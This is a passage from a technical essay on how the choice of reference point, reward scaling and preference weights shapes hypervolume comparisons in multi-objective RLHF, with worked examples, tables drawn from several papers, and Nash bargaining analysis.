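One option is to use the scores of the model before training as the reference point. *APEX* (2026), which trains an image generator on four rewards, does this in its main results. The hypervolume then measures improvement over the base model, and it is zero for a model that gets worse on even one reward. For example, a comparison model trained only to render text correctly raised its text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92, but its hypervolume was zero because its scores on two measures of image quality fell from 4.07 to 4.06 and from 5.39 to 5.32.

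For its training curves and ablations, *APEX* instead sets the reference point using scores from early in training, which are below the base model's on all four rewards. Recomputing the main results from this lower point keeps the four trained models in the same order but changes the gaps between them a great deal. The text-only model now has about half the hypervolume of a model trained with equal fixed weights, and the *APEX* model has 2.3 times the hypervolume of that fixed-weight model, down from eleven times. Such ratios therefore mean little without the reference point.

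Other papers set the reference point slightly below the worst score on each reward among everything they compare. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, use the lowest score over all methods and preference weights, minus 10% of the range. *Multi-Objective Hierarchical Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the worst point over all runs and methods, with an offset of 1%, for several of its benchmarks. The advantage is that every measured point beats the reference point on every reward, so it can add to the hypervolume.

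The disadvantage is that a method's hypervolume depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose a developer compares A and B under the 10% rule and then adds a third candidate, C, with scores (0.1, 0.1). Every model in A and B dominates C, but adding C lowers the reference point from 0.24 to 0.02 on both rewards, which changes the choice from A to B.

| Rule | Reference point | A | B | Winner |
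|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on both rewards | (0, 0) | 0.36 | 0.45 | B |
| Scores of a base model at 0.2 on both | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.16 | 0.13 | A |
| Worst score in A and B | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.09 | 0 | A |
| Worst score in A and B, minus 10% of the range | (0.24, 0.24) | 0.13 | 0.08 | A |
| Worst score in A, B and C, minus 10% of the range | (0.02, 0.02) | 0.34 | 0.41 | B |

This could matter in published comparisons. On a summarisation task, Lee and colleagues report a hypervolume of 1.478 for their own method and 1.470 for Bone Soups. If the two methods' best scores on one reward differ by 0.1, moving the reference point by 0.1 on the other reward changes the gap between their hypervolumes by 0.01, which is more than the 0.008 lead. Leaving a weak method out of the comparison could move the reference point that far.

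Research on combinatorial optimisation offers a way to keep all the points inside the box without this dependence. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) generates random solutions separately from the methods under comparison, takes the non-dominated ones, and sets the reference point below their worst value on each objective by 10% of their range. *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses the same rule because a reference point just below the worst values can still leave poor methods with a hypervolume of zero. In RLHF, a developer could replace the random solutions with models from an earlier project, as long as the same reward models score them.

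### How large the margin should be

The distance of the reference point below the worst score determines how much the ends of the front add to the hypervolume. *Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions* (Shang, Ishibuchi and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule for setting this distance. For a straight front from (1, 0) to (0, 1) with k evenly spaced points, the rule puts the reference point at −1/(k − 1) on both objectives. Each point then covers an equal area that no other point covers.

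For eleven points, the rule gives a margin of 0.1, the same 10% that Lee and colleagues use. Each point then covers an area of 0.01 that no other point covers. With a margin of 1%, that area falls to 0.001 for each end point, a tenth as much as for a point in the middle. With no margin, the end points add nothing, which is why B scores zero when measured from (0.3, 0.3) in the table above.

With three rewards, the rule replaces k − 1 with the number of steps along one edge of the grid. The grid of 66 preference weights has ten steps per edge, so the margin is again 10%. The rule gives equal contributions only when the front is straight and evenly spaced, and real fronts are rarely either. It still shows that margins of 1% and 10% are substantially different choices.

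### Rescaling the rewards

Reward models have no common scale, so a developer may want to convert their scores to similar ranges before computing hypervolumes. This is harmless if the same conversion applies to every candidate and to the reference point. Multiplying the first reward by 10 makes every rectangle ten times as wide, so all hypervolumes grow tenfold and the ranking stays the same. Adding a constant to a reward shifts the points and the reference point by the same amount, which leaves the hypervolumes unchanged.

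The reference point has to be rescaled with the scores. If the first reward is multiplied by ten, A becomes (6, 0.6) and B becomes (9, 0.3) and (3, 0.9). With the reference point rescaled to (2, 0.2), A still has the larger hypervolume, 1.6 to 1.3. If the developer leaves the reference point at (0.2, 0.2), B has the larger hypervolume, 2.56 to 2.32.

Only linear conversions of this kind are sure to preserve the ranking. Cubing all the scores in A and B preserves every dominance relation, but it reverses the result for the reference point (0, 0), giving A the larger hypervolume, 0.047 to 0.039. This can also happen with real reward models. Lee and colleagues measure humour with a classifier's logit, which can take any value, but another developer might use its probability, which lies between 0 and 1. The relation between the two is nonlinear, so they can produce different hypervolume rankings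 of the same models.

Another common conversion maps the lowest score on each reward to 0 and the highest to 1. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) does this and uses the origin as the reference point. If the lowest and highest scores come from all the candidates together, this is equivalent to setting the reference point at the worst score on each reward, with no margin. A then becomes (0.5, 0.5), with a hypervolume of 0.25, and B becomes (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a hypervolume of zero.

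Normalising each candidate by its own lowest and highest scores is worse, because it removes the differences that the developer wants to measure. B again becomes (1, 0) and (0, 1), but so does a much poorer front with scores (0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5), which B dominates completely. The two fronts then have equal hypervolumes from any reference point. A can't be normalised this way, because its lowest and highest scores are the same and the formula divides by zero.

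To get hypervolumes between 0 and 1, a developer can safely divide every candidate's hypervolume by the same number. *Evolving Neural Solvers for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) divides by the volume of one fixed box for each problem and lists the box's two corners.

### Measuring every front at the same preference weights

Adding a point to a front never lowers its hypervolume. A front measured at more preference weights therefore tends to score higher, even if the underlying trade-off is the same. On the straight front from (1, 0) to (0, 1), with the reference point at (−0.1, −0.1), the hypervolume of k evenly spaced points is

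0.71 − 1/(2(k − 1)).

Three points give a hypervolume of 0.46 and eleven give 0.66, a 43% increase that comes only from denser sampling. Using more than eleven points would add little, since the whole line gives 0.71.

This does not affect the candidates for β, because Xie and colleagues measure each of them at the same eleven weights. The problem arises when they compare merged models with MORLHF, which trains a separate model for each preference weight. In their question-answering results, the MORLHF fronts have only two or three points, while the merged fronts have nine to eleven. They mark MORLHF with an asterisk in the table but never explain it, so it is unclear whether they trained only two or three models per pair of rewards, or trained more and dropped the dominated ones.

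If the developer trained MORLHF at only two or three weights, its hypervolume understates what direct training can reach. Limited compute would be an understandable reason for training so few models. Lee and colleagues needed 102 GPU-hours to train MORLHF at all eleven weights for harmlessness and helpfulness, against 19 for Rewarded Soups. The developer can make the comparison fair without more training by reducing the merged front to the weights at which directly trained models exist. With direct training at weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, for example, the developer would compute both hypervolumes from three models each.

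Each candidate must use the same number of weights, even if the fronts end up with different numbers of points. In the toy problem, β = 0.6 loses one point from its front, which reflects a real weakness of that candidate. Adding a weight to bring the front back to eleven points would partly hide this weakness.

For three rewards, Xie and colleagues use 66 preference weights and Lee and colleagues use 13, so their hypervolumes would not be comparable even if the two papers used the same reward models and reference points.

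### What to write down before scoring the candidates

A developer who picks the reference point after seeing the fronts can often choose the winner, as the A and B example shows. The following choices should therefore be on record before any candidate has a score:

- **The rewards.** Record the version of each reward model, whether high or low scores are better, and the exact constants of any conversion. *Multi-Objective Generative Optimization via Expected Hypervolume Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports both the scaling and the reference point for each task, since together they determine what the hypervolume measures.
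- **The reference point, as numbers.** A rule such as "the worst score minus 10%" is not enough, because its result changes whenever someone adds a candidate.
- **The preference weights.** Every candidate needs the same list, including any candidate that joins the comparison later.
- **The treatment of points outside the box.** They should contribute zero, and the developer should report how many there were for each candidate. If most of a front lies outside, the hypervolume describes only the remainder.

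For choosing β, a good reference point is the lowest score on each reward at which the developer would still release the model. Models that fall below it on either reward add nothing to the hypervolume, which is appropriate because the developer has no use for them. The scores of the fine-tuned starting model are a convenient basis for the reference point because they are available before any of the short runs, but using them unchanged is risky. A model at the end of a front often improves one reward while falling below the starting score on the other, and it would then add nothing to the hypervolume, like the text-only model in *APEX*.

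A second reference point, further away than the first, is also worth writing down. *Hypervolume-based column-and-constraint generation for bi-objective two-stage robust mixed-integer programs* (2026) calls the reference point a modelling input and solves the same problems once with each of two admissible choices. A developer choosing β can repeat the calculation without new training or answers, because it uses the same scores. If the two reference points select different values of β, the developer has to decide how much the users at the ends of the front matter.

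## What hypervolume leaves out about a front

In the caption to their short-run results, Xie and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that hypervolume represents a front's overall performance. The assumption holds when one candidate's front dominates another's. When the fronts cross, hypervolume ranks them by area, and the candidate with more area may serve users worse.

### When one front dominates another

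One front dominates another if the two differ and, for every model on the second, the first has a model at least as good on every reward. The first front then covers everything the second covers and more, so its hypervolume is larger as long as the extra area lies beyond the reference point. Friedrich and colleagues call this property strict Pareto compliance. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (Branke, 2023) lists only one other known measure that has it.

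*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) points out that the best front any models could reach has the largest possible hypervolume, because no model can add area beyond it.

Selecting β by hypervolume therefore never picks a front that another candidate dominates, provided every front lies beyond the reference point. Hypervolume and dominance agreed in an experiment by Yang and colleagues on helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Starting each user's training from a shared model raised hypervolume from 0.728 to 0.820, and the resulting front also dominated the other in plots of two rewards at a time.

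### When fronts cross

A front can have a larger hypervolume than another without dominating it. Neither the one-model front nor the two-model front in the previous section dominated the other, and which had the larger hypervolume depended on the reference point.

Hypervolume does correspond to one kind of preference. Suppose each user has a minimum acceptable score on each reward, and these minimums are spread evenly over a box that starts at the reference point and contains all the fronts. Then hypervolume divided by the size of the box is the share of users who can find a model that meets all their minimums. Nobody has asked real users for their minimums, which are unlikely to be spread this way.

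*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) warns that a single extreme model can add a lot of hypervolume even if users have little interest in it, while a valuable model close to existing ones may add hardly any. Suppose a front has models at (0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.5), with the reference point at (0, 0). Adding a model at (0.9, 0.1) increases the hypervolume by 0.03. Adding one at (0.58, 0.58) increases it by only 0.0064, although a user who weights the two objectives equally would choose this model.

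### Where hypervolume favours placing the models

A limited number of models can cover only part of a smooth front, so their hypervolume also depends on their spacing. Write the front as y = f(x), where x is the first reward and y the second. The area that only model i covers is

(xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)(f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ₊₁)).

On a straight front, this area is largest when xᵢ is halfway between its neighbours, so even spacing gives the largest hypervolume. The best spacing is different on curved fronts. For the front y = c/x between x = 1 and x = c, Friedrich and colleagues prove that hypervolume is largest when each x is a fixed multiple of the one before. With c = 16 and five models, the best values of x are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Measured from (0, 0), these models have a hypervolume of 48, compared with 44.3 for five models at equal steps in x.

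*Theory of the Hypervolume Indicator* shows that, for two objectives, the best density of models at x becomes proportional to √(−f′(x)), the square root of the front's steepness, as the number of models grows. Experiments in the same paper show that this is a good approximation for small numbers of models too. The best density depends only on the slope, so it makes no difference whether the front bulges outwards or inwards. Even spacing is therefore best only where the front is straight.

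Users choose by a different rule. A user who puts weight w on the first reward gets the highest weighted sum where −f′(x) = w/(1 − w). If users' weights are spread evenly, many of them want models where the front curves sharply.

The two rules can conflict. On a front shaped like a quarter circle, the 15 degrees at each end together make up a third of the arc. If users' weights are evenly spread, 42% of users fall in these end sections, but the spacing that maximises hypervolume puts only 21% of the models there. Moving models from the ends towards the middle could therefore raise hypervolume while matching these users less well.

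Maximising hypervolume can still give good coverage. Friedrich and colleagues measure coverage by the smallest factor by which the models' scores must be multiplied for every point on the front to be matched by at least one model. On straight fronts and on y = c/x, the models that maximise hypervolume are also the best by this measure if both ends of the front must be included. With twelve models on a quarter-circle front, maximising hypervolume gives a factor of 1.025, while the best possible is 1.021. The gap is much larger on some fronts that bend inwards and extend much further on one objective than on the other.

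With three rewards, the spacing that maximises hypervolume may be uneven even on a straight front. Shang and colleagues consider a front on which the first two rewards rise together while the third falls. With models at (0, 0, 1), (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1, 0), moving the middle one to (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) raises the volume that only it covers from 0.375 to 0.384, because a gain on the quality shared by the first two rewards counts twice. A developer with two reward models that measure nearly the same thing should therefore expect hypervolume to favour that quality.

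### Rewards-in-Context: more hypervolume, less control

The Bone Soups results include a case in which hypervolume and control disagree. Rewards-in-Context uses supervised training to teach one model to follow target reward values written in its prompt. For the faithfulness and likeability of Reddit summaries, Xie and colleagues report these results:

| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Controllability | Models on the front |
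|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.61 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 11 |
| Bone Soups | 1.12 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 11 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.23 | 2.03 | 0.82 | 6 |

Controllability is the share of pairs of preference weights for which every reward changes in the same direction as its weight. Eleven weights make 55 pairs, so Rewards-in-Context's score of 0.82 means that it got about 45 of them right. At five of the eleven settings, users receive a model that the model at another setting dominates. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model has difficulty learning the difference between values such as 0.1 and 0.2 in a prompt through supervised training.

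Hypervolume does not fall when a method produces a dominated model, because such a model neither adds nor removes area. It also does not depend on which user receives which model. If a developer reversed the control, so that users who asked for faithful summaries got the most likeable ones, hypervolume would stay the same, but the controllability of a method that had scored 1 would drop to 0.

Despite its poor control, Rewards-in-Context also has the higher mean inner product, which is the average weighted reward that users get at the weights they ask for. A developer could avoid the dominated settings by scoring all eleven in advance and giving each user the one with the highest weighted reward, but this would leave at most six distinct trade-offs to offer. Bone Soups would be the better choice for an adjustable control that has to respond predictably to small changes.

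### Measures to report with hypervolume

Each of the following measures captures something that hypervolume can miss.

| Measure | Calculation | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean inner product | Average weighted reward of the models users receive at each preference weight | Users get low rewards at the weights they ask for |
| Controllability | Share of pairs of weights with all rewards in the right order | The control moves rewards the wrong way |
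| Sparsity | Average squared distance between models at neighbouring weights | Small changes in weight cause large jumps |
| Spacing | Standard deviation of each model's distance to its nearest neighbour | Models cluster and leave gaps |
| Inverted generational distance | Distance from each of a set of target points on the true front to the nearest model, added up | Part of the front is missing |
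| Worst-served preference | Lowest weighted reward at any preference weight | A good average hides badly served users |
| Expected utility | Average utility over a stated distribution of users | The front suits users the developer does not have |

Xie and colleagues use hypervolume, mean inner product and controllability as their main measures, and consult sparsity and spacing only when those are very close. They do this because eleven models are too few for a convincing estimate of sparsity or spacing, and because a better front usually covers a wider range, which increases the distances between its models. A method that gave every user the same model would have a perfect sparsity of zero. In their results for helpfulness and harmlessness, Rewards-in-Context has a much better sparsity than Bone Soups (0.07 against 0.33) but a much lower hypervolume (0.45 against 1.24).

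Inverted generational distance is hard to use here because, as Branke notes, the true front is unknown in real problems. A developer could take the target points from the best candidate models, but adding a candidate could then change the result. A variant called IGD⁺, the other measure Branke lists as Pareto compliant, counts only the objectives on which a model falls short of its target.

Lee and colleagues report the weighted reward for the worst-served preference and the gap between the best- and worst-served preferences. They warn that a small gap can also mean the model ignores the user's weights. On helpfulness and harmlessness, for example, Panacea has a smaller gap than Rewarded Soups (1.25 against 2.03) but also a lower mean inner product (0.77 against 0.98).

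These measures can disagree completely. On the summary task in the same paper, each of the four measures has a different winner:

| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Worst-served preference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' method | **1.478** | 0.604 | −0.282 | 2.153 |
| Panacea | 0.790 | **0.670** | −0.618 | 3.139 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | **−0.184** | 2.256 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.321 | 0.331 | −0.244 | **1.324** |

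Panacea has the highest average even though it has the lowest hypervolume and the worst results for its worst-served users. Some of the leads, including the hypervolume lead over Bone Soups, are small compared with the variation between training runs. Lee and colleagues also note that the two reward models score summaries almost independently, which leaves little trade-off to measure. On both of their two-reward tasks with the BeaverTails dataset, one method came first on all four measures.

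Hypervolume and mean inner product disagree more in *UniARM*'s comparison of two methods that steer a model as it writes. On helpfulness and harmlessness, GenARM has a 10% larger hypervolume than MOD but a 25% lower mean inner product.

Another measure matters for the choice of β only if it would have led to a different value. In the short runs of Bone Soups on question answering, mean inner product ranks the three candidates in the same order as hypervolume for every pair of rewards, so using it instead would not have changed the published selection.

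Hypervolume and mean inner product agree less after full training. For completeness and relevance, hypervolume ranges from 0.83 to 0.89 across the three values of β, while the mean inner product is 0.61 for all of them. This fits a warning in *Pareto Conditioned Networks* that hypervolume can change without a significant change in expected utility. For factuality and completeness, β = 0.6 gives a slightly larger hypervolume than β = 0.7, but a lower mean inner product (0.85 against 0.88) and lower controllability (0.93 against 0.98).

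### Replacing area with average utility

If the developer knows who the users are, the average utility they would get from each candidate is a more direct basis for choosing β. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the expected utility of a front F as

EU(F) = E_w[max over v in F of w · v],

where w is a user's vector of preference weights and v a model's vector of rewards. The formula assumes that each user gets the best model on the front for their weights. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the reward of the model that the system actually delivers for w. Mean inner product is this second version with users spread evenly over the tested weights.

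The difference between the two versions is the utility users lose because the system gives them the wrong model. For example, in the two-parameter toy problem with β = 0.6, a user who wants only r₂ would do better with the model for a user who puts 90% of the weight on r₂.

In the same toy problem, the distribution of users can change which candidate is best. For each candidate, the table gives the average gap between the highest weighted reward a user could get and the weighted reward from the model delivered for that user's weights. The candidate with the smallest average gap also has the highest average utility.

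| Users | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 | β = 1 (Rewarded Soups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all eleven weights | 0.14 | **0.08** | 0.46 |
| Spread evenly over the five weights from 0.3 to 0.7 | **0.002** | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Half want only r₁ and half want only r₂ | 0.55 | 0.31 | **0** |

Each group of users has a different best β. With the reference point at (−6, −6), hypervolume selects β = 0.6, which is right for users whose weights are in the middle of the range. For users spread evenly over all the weights, average utility selects β = 0.8 instead.

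A developer who cares most about the worst-served users also has to decide what "worst-served" means. The largest shortfall for any of the eleven weights is 0.87 with β = 0.6, 0.50 with β = 0.8 and 0.94 with β = 1, so β = 0.8 is best by that measure. But if the developer compares the lowest weighted rewards, as Lee and colleagues do, β = 0.6 is best. The lowest weighted reward belongs to a user with a weight near the middle. Even the best attainable model scores badly for that user, and β = 0.6 matches it.

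The best argument for hypervolume is that it needs no distribution of users. A developer may have to choose β before the product has any users, and an invented distribution could be as arbitrary as area. Expected utility also needs a formula for what users value. With the usual weighted sum, a model in a dent in the front, such as B in the first section, adds hypervolume but no expected utility. This difference matters if some users have minimum requirements that a weighted sum cannot express.

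Unlike expected utility, hypervolume needs a reference point. A developer with some idea of which results matter can use a weighted hypervolume, which counts some regions of objective space more than others. *Hypervolume based multiobjective optimization* extends the results on the best placement of models to weighted hypervolume.

However, choosing by average utility may not require detailed knowledge of the users. Suppose the users in the toy problem are a mixture of the last two groups in the table. Among the three candidates, β = 0.6 is best if fewer than 14% of users want only one reward, β = 0.8 is best if between 14% and 71% do, and β = 1 is best if more than 71% do. A developer who knows only that between a quarter and a half of users want a single reward can therefore choose β = 0.8.

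## Choosing a weight for one model instead of a front

Many developers deploy one model for all their users, so they need a single preference weight w. Each candidate w then gives one model instead of a front. If that model has average scores f₁ and f₂ and the reference point is (r₁, r₂), its hypervolume is

(f₁ − r₁)(f₂ − r₂).

Maximising such a product of gains is a well-known rule for settling a bargain between two people. When a developer uses it to compare models, the reference point determines how much each reward counts.

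### The Nash bargaining solution

Maximising the hypervolume of a single result is the same as applying John Nash's 1950 bargaining rule, with two rewards in place of two people and the reference point in place of the disagreement point, which is what each person gets if they fail to agree. The rule picks the outcome with the largest product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point. Nash proved that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, provided that the set of outcomes is closed, bounded and convex and that at least one outcome is better for both people than the disagreement point (Vazirani, 2009, *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*).

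Most developers would want three of the axioms to hold. No attainable model dominates the chosen one. Changing the units or the zero of a reward does not change the choice, as long as the reference point changes with it. Dropping a losing candidate does not change the choice either, if the reference point stays fixed. The fourth axiom, symmetry, is harder to accept. If swapping the two rewards leaves the problem unchanged, both must receive the same gain, even if the developer thinks harmlessness matters far more than humour.

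The disagreement point also has a clearer meaning in bargaining than in model selection. In bargaining, it is the fallback each person gets if they fail to agree. Model selection involves no negotiation, so the closest equivalent is the model that the developer would otherwise release. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes bargaining as multi-objective optimisation with a reference point, and notes that designers have to specify the fallback but usually leave it implicit.

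### The weight that a reference point implies

Maximising the product gives the same result as maximising its logarithm, log(f₁ − r₁) + log(f₂ − r₂). Suppose a small step along the front raises f₁ by δ and lowers f₂ by sδ, where s is the steepness of the front. The logarithm changes by

δ/(f₁ − r₁) − sδ/(f₂ − r₂).

At the best point this change is zero, so s = (f₂ − r₂)/(f₁ − r₁). A weighted sum, as the previous section noted, is largest where s = w₁/w₂. The product and the weighted sum therefore choose the same point when

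w₁/w₂ = (f₂ − r₂)/(f₁ − r₁).

The reward with the smaller gain over the reference point gets the larger weight. With more than two rewards, each weight is proportional to 1/(fᵢ − rᵢ), where fᵢ − rᵢ is the gain on reward i.

For example, suppose the front is the quarter circle f₁² + f₂² = 1, with both scores between 0 and 1. With the reference point at (0, 0), the product of the two scores' gains over the reference point is largest at (0.71, 0.71), which implies w₁ = 0.50. Moving the reference point to (0.5, 0) changes the implied weight, even though the developer has the same models to choose from. Setting the derivative of the product to zero now gives 2f₁² − 0.5f₁ − 1 = 0, so f₁ = 0.84 and f₂ = 0.54. The ratio w₁/w₂ is then 0.54/0.34, or about 1.57, and w₁ is 0.61.

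| Reference point | Chosen point | Implied w₁ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0) | (0.84, 0.54) | 0.61 |
| (0.8, 0) | (0.93, 0.36) | 0.72 |
| (0, −1) | (0.87, 0.50) | 0.63 |
| (0, −10) | (1.00, 0.10) | 0.91 |

Raising the reference point on one reward, or lowering it on the other, increases the first reward's weight. A developer can easily shift the weight by accident, for example by setting a very low reference score for harmlessness so that no candidate falls below it. Every candidate then has a large gain on harmlessness, the differences between these gains become proportionally small, and the product mostly rewards helpfulness. Choosing the reference point therefore involves the same value judgement as choosing w.

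The formula can also guide the search for w. With the reference point at (0.5, 0), training with w₁ = 0.5 gives the point (0.71, 0.71), where the formula returns 0.77. This is above 0.5, so a higher w₁ would increase the product. Training with w₁ = 0.7 gives (0.92, 0.39), where the formula returns 0.48, so 0.7 is too high and the best weight lies between 0.5 and 0.7. In RLHF this method is only approximate, because the KL penalty also affects which point training reaches. The steepness of the front equals w₁/w₂ exactly only if models trained with neighbouring weights have the same KL divergence from the reference model.

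The derivation also requires a front without dents. In the five-model example from the first section, B scores (4, 5), and no weight gives it the highest weighted sum. But with the reference point at (0, 3), B has a product of 8, compared with 6 for A and 7 for C, and D falls below the reference point. The formula returns w₁ = 1/3 for B, but a weighted sum with that weight selects A. If the winner lies in a dent, the developer should keep the trained model rather than rely on the implied weight to find it again.

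### How far away the reference point is

Miranda and Von Zuben (2016), in *Single-Solution Hypervolume Maximization and its use for Improving Generalization of Neural Networks*, used the product for a different purpose. They treated the loss on each training example as a separate objective, with a shared reference value μ, and maximised the sum of log(μ − lossᵢ). Each example's weight in the gradient is then proportional to 1/(μ − lossᵢ), so examples with higher losses get more weight.

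They proved that as the reference point μ grows, the weights become equal and the objective approaches the average loss used in ordinary training. As μ falls towards the highest loss, all the weight moves to the worst example, so the objective depends almost entirely on the worst result.

They tested this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with a small convolutional network. They set μ slightly above the highest loss in each batch. With μ 0.1% above that loss, the worst example has about 500 times the weight of an example with half its loss. Over 20 runs, the network misclassified 67.5 test images on average, compared with 80.8 for training on the average loss. Starting with this margin and widening it during training reduced the errors further, to 62.9. Keeping a margin of 0.01% throughout did badly, probably because training then concentrated on a few examples the network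 could not learn. A margin of 100% gave nearly the same results as the average loss.

Using one value of μ made sense because every objective was the same loss on a different image. Helpfulness and harmlessness have no common scale, so a developer has to choose each coordinate of the reference point separately. Miranda and Von Zuben note that anyone who knows in advance how important each example is can express this through the reference point.

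### Balance between rewards

The product of the gains is zero if the gain on any reward is zero. Maximizing it therefore never selects a model with zero gain on one reward when another model has positive gains on all of them, but maximizing a weighted sum can. For example, on a straight front from (1.1, 0) to (0, 1), a sum with equal weights selects (1.1, 0), while the product of gains measured from (0, 0) selects (0.55, 0.5).

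Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this property in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write summaries, sampling eight for each document. For each quality, they calculated how far a summary scored above the lowest of the eight and added 0.1 to avoid zeros. The summary's reward was the product of these numbers. They compared this with training on an equally weighted sum.

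On a dataset of US bills, the weighted sum lowered consistency with the source from 0.843 before training to 0.823, while the product raised it to 0.853. The average over four qualities was 0.928 with the product and 0.912 with the sum. On news articles, the average was 0.943 with the product and 0.922 with the sum, but the product scored lower on relevance (0.934 versus 0.954). The same automatic evaluator provided the training rewards and the final scores, so these results do not show whether readers would prefer the summaries.

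Song and colleagues apply the product to each answer, whereas a developer choosing w applies it to average scores. The two results can differ greatly. If half of a model's answers score (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), the product of its average scores is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the product for every answer is zero. A high product of averages therefore does not mean that individual answers are balanced.

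### Importance and scale

A developer can drop the symmetry axiom and still use the product. Vazirani describes a generalisation by Ehud Kalai that raises each gain to a power. Squaring the first reward's gain has the same effect as adding another person to the bargain with the same interests as the first. On the quarter circle with the reference point at (0, 0), this squaring moves the chosen point to (0.82, 0.58) and the implied w₁ from 0.50 to 0.59. But the developer has to choose the powers, which is no easier than choosing w.

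As with fronts, a nonlinear transformation of one reward can change the choice. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two people divide a pie. The first values a share x at x, and the second values the remainder at √(1 − x). The product of their values is largest when the first person gets two thirds. If the second person valued the remainder at 1 − x, each would get half. A reward model whose scores flatten out at high quality can shift the choice in the same way.

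The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another bargaining rule, divides each gain over the reference point by the largest gain attainable on that reward, then picks the point on the front where these fractions are equal. On the quarter circle with the reference point at (0.5, 0), this gives (0.8, 0.6) and an implied w₁ of 0.57, compared with 0.61 for the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the gains. This fits a remark in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) that the Nash solution tends to react more strongly to one side's advantage.

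Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, use an extension for finite sets of candidates, which chooses the non-dominated candidate whose smallest fraction is largest. This extension can also rank candidates that fall below the reference point. Suppose the developer uses the starting model's scores, (0.7, 0.7), as the reference point, and the trained models lie on the quarter circle. Training with w₁ = 0.4 gives (0.55, 0.83), and w₁ = 0.7 gives (0.92, 0.39). Each model falls below 0.7 on one reward, so both have a hypervolume of zero and the product cannot rank them. Their smallest fractions are about −0.5 and −1.0, so the rule chooses the first model, which loses less on its worse reward.

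### How *APEX* scores a single checkpoint

*APEX*, the image-generation paper discussed earlier, reports the hypervolume of one final checkpoint per method, with the base model as the reference point. The paper calls this hypervolume a "scalar proxy for overall improvement magnitude" and says that it does not measure the diversity of a set of models. Each hypervolume is the product of a checkpoint's gains over the base model on each reward, so the *APEX* model's elevenfold lead over the model trained with equal fixed weights is the product of one ratio per reward.

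| Reward | Gain with fixed weights | Gain with *APEX* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| PickScore (human preference) | 0.90 | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 0.17 | 0.35 | 2.06 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.12 | 0.53 | 4.42 |

The largest factor comes from the aesthetic score, on which the fixed-weight model barely improved. The base model scored 5.39, the fixed-weight model 5.51 and the other model 5.92. The difference between the two trained models is modest, but one gain is more than four times the other. If the base model had scored 5.35, the overall ratio would have been 8.8. *APEX* reports single training runs, and another seed or set of prompts could easily change which model's gain matters more to the total.

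The product also implies an exchange rate between the two scores, which a developer can check. For the fixed-weight model, raising the aesthetic score by 0.1 increases the hypervolume as much as raising text accuracy by 0.24. Its accuracy is already 0.88, so even perfect text would add less than the 0.1 aesthetic gain. For the *APEX* model, 0.1 on the aesthetic score is equivalent to only 0.045 in accuracy. The product is a poor basis for choosing a model if the developer finds these rates unreasonable.

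### Stated priorities and required minimums

A developer who can state an exchange rate between the rewards does not need a reference point. If one point of helpfulness is worth two points of harmlessness, then w₁/w₂ = 2, and the best candidate is the one with the highest weighted sum of measured scores. On the quarter circle, the best point is (0.89, 0.45). The best candidate may not be the one trained with w₁ = 2/3, because training may not reach the best point for that weight. The exchange rate depends on the units of the rewards, so the developer has to restate it after changing a reward model.

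Sometimes a minimum is easier to state. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) maximises one reward while requiring the others to reach set thresholds, although it does this during text generation, not training. To show how a threshold might be found, it compares a reward model's harmlessness scores, which ranged from −36 to 0, with GPT-4's judgements of the same answers. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, which makes −12 a possible minimum.

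Among several trained candidates, the developer picks the most helpful one whose average harmlessness meets the minimum. This also implies a weight. On the quarter circle, requiring f₂ ≥ 0.8 gives (0.6, 0.8), the point that a weighted sum selects with w₁ = 0.43. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows that, with a KL penalty and a limit on harm, finding the best policy reduces to finding one such weight, the multiplier on the harm score. With more rewards, a developer can state weights for some and set minimums for others. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) does this by combining the stated weights with multipliers for the rewards that have a required minimum.

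Using the same minimum as the reference point, (0, 0.8), gives a different result. The product then selects (0.36, 0.93), which has more harmlessness but 40% less helpfulness than is available at the minimum. This is sensible if harmlessness above 0.8 is still valuable, but wasteful if 0.8 is enough.

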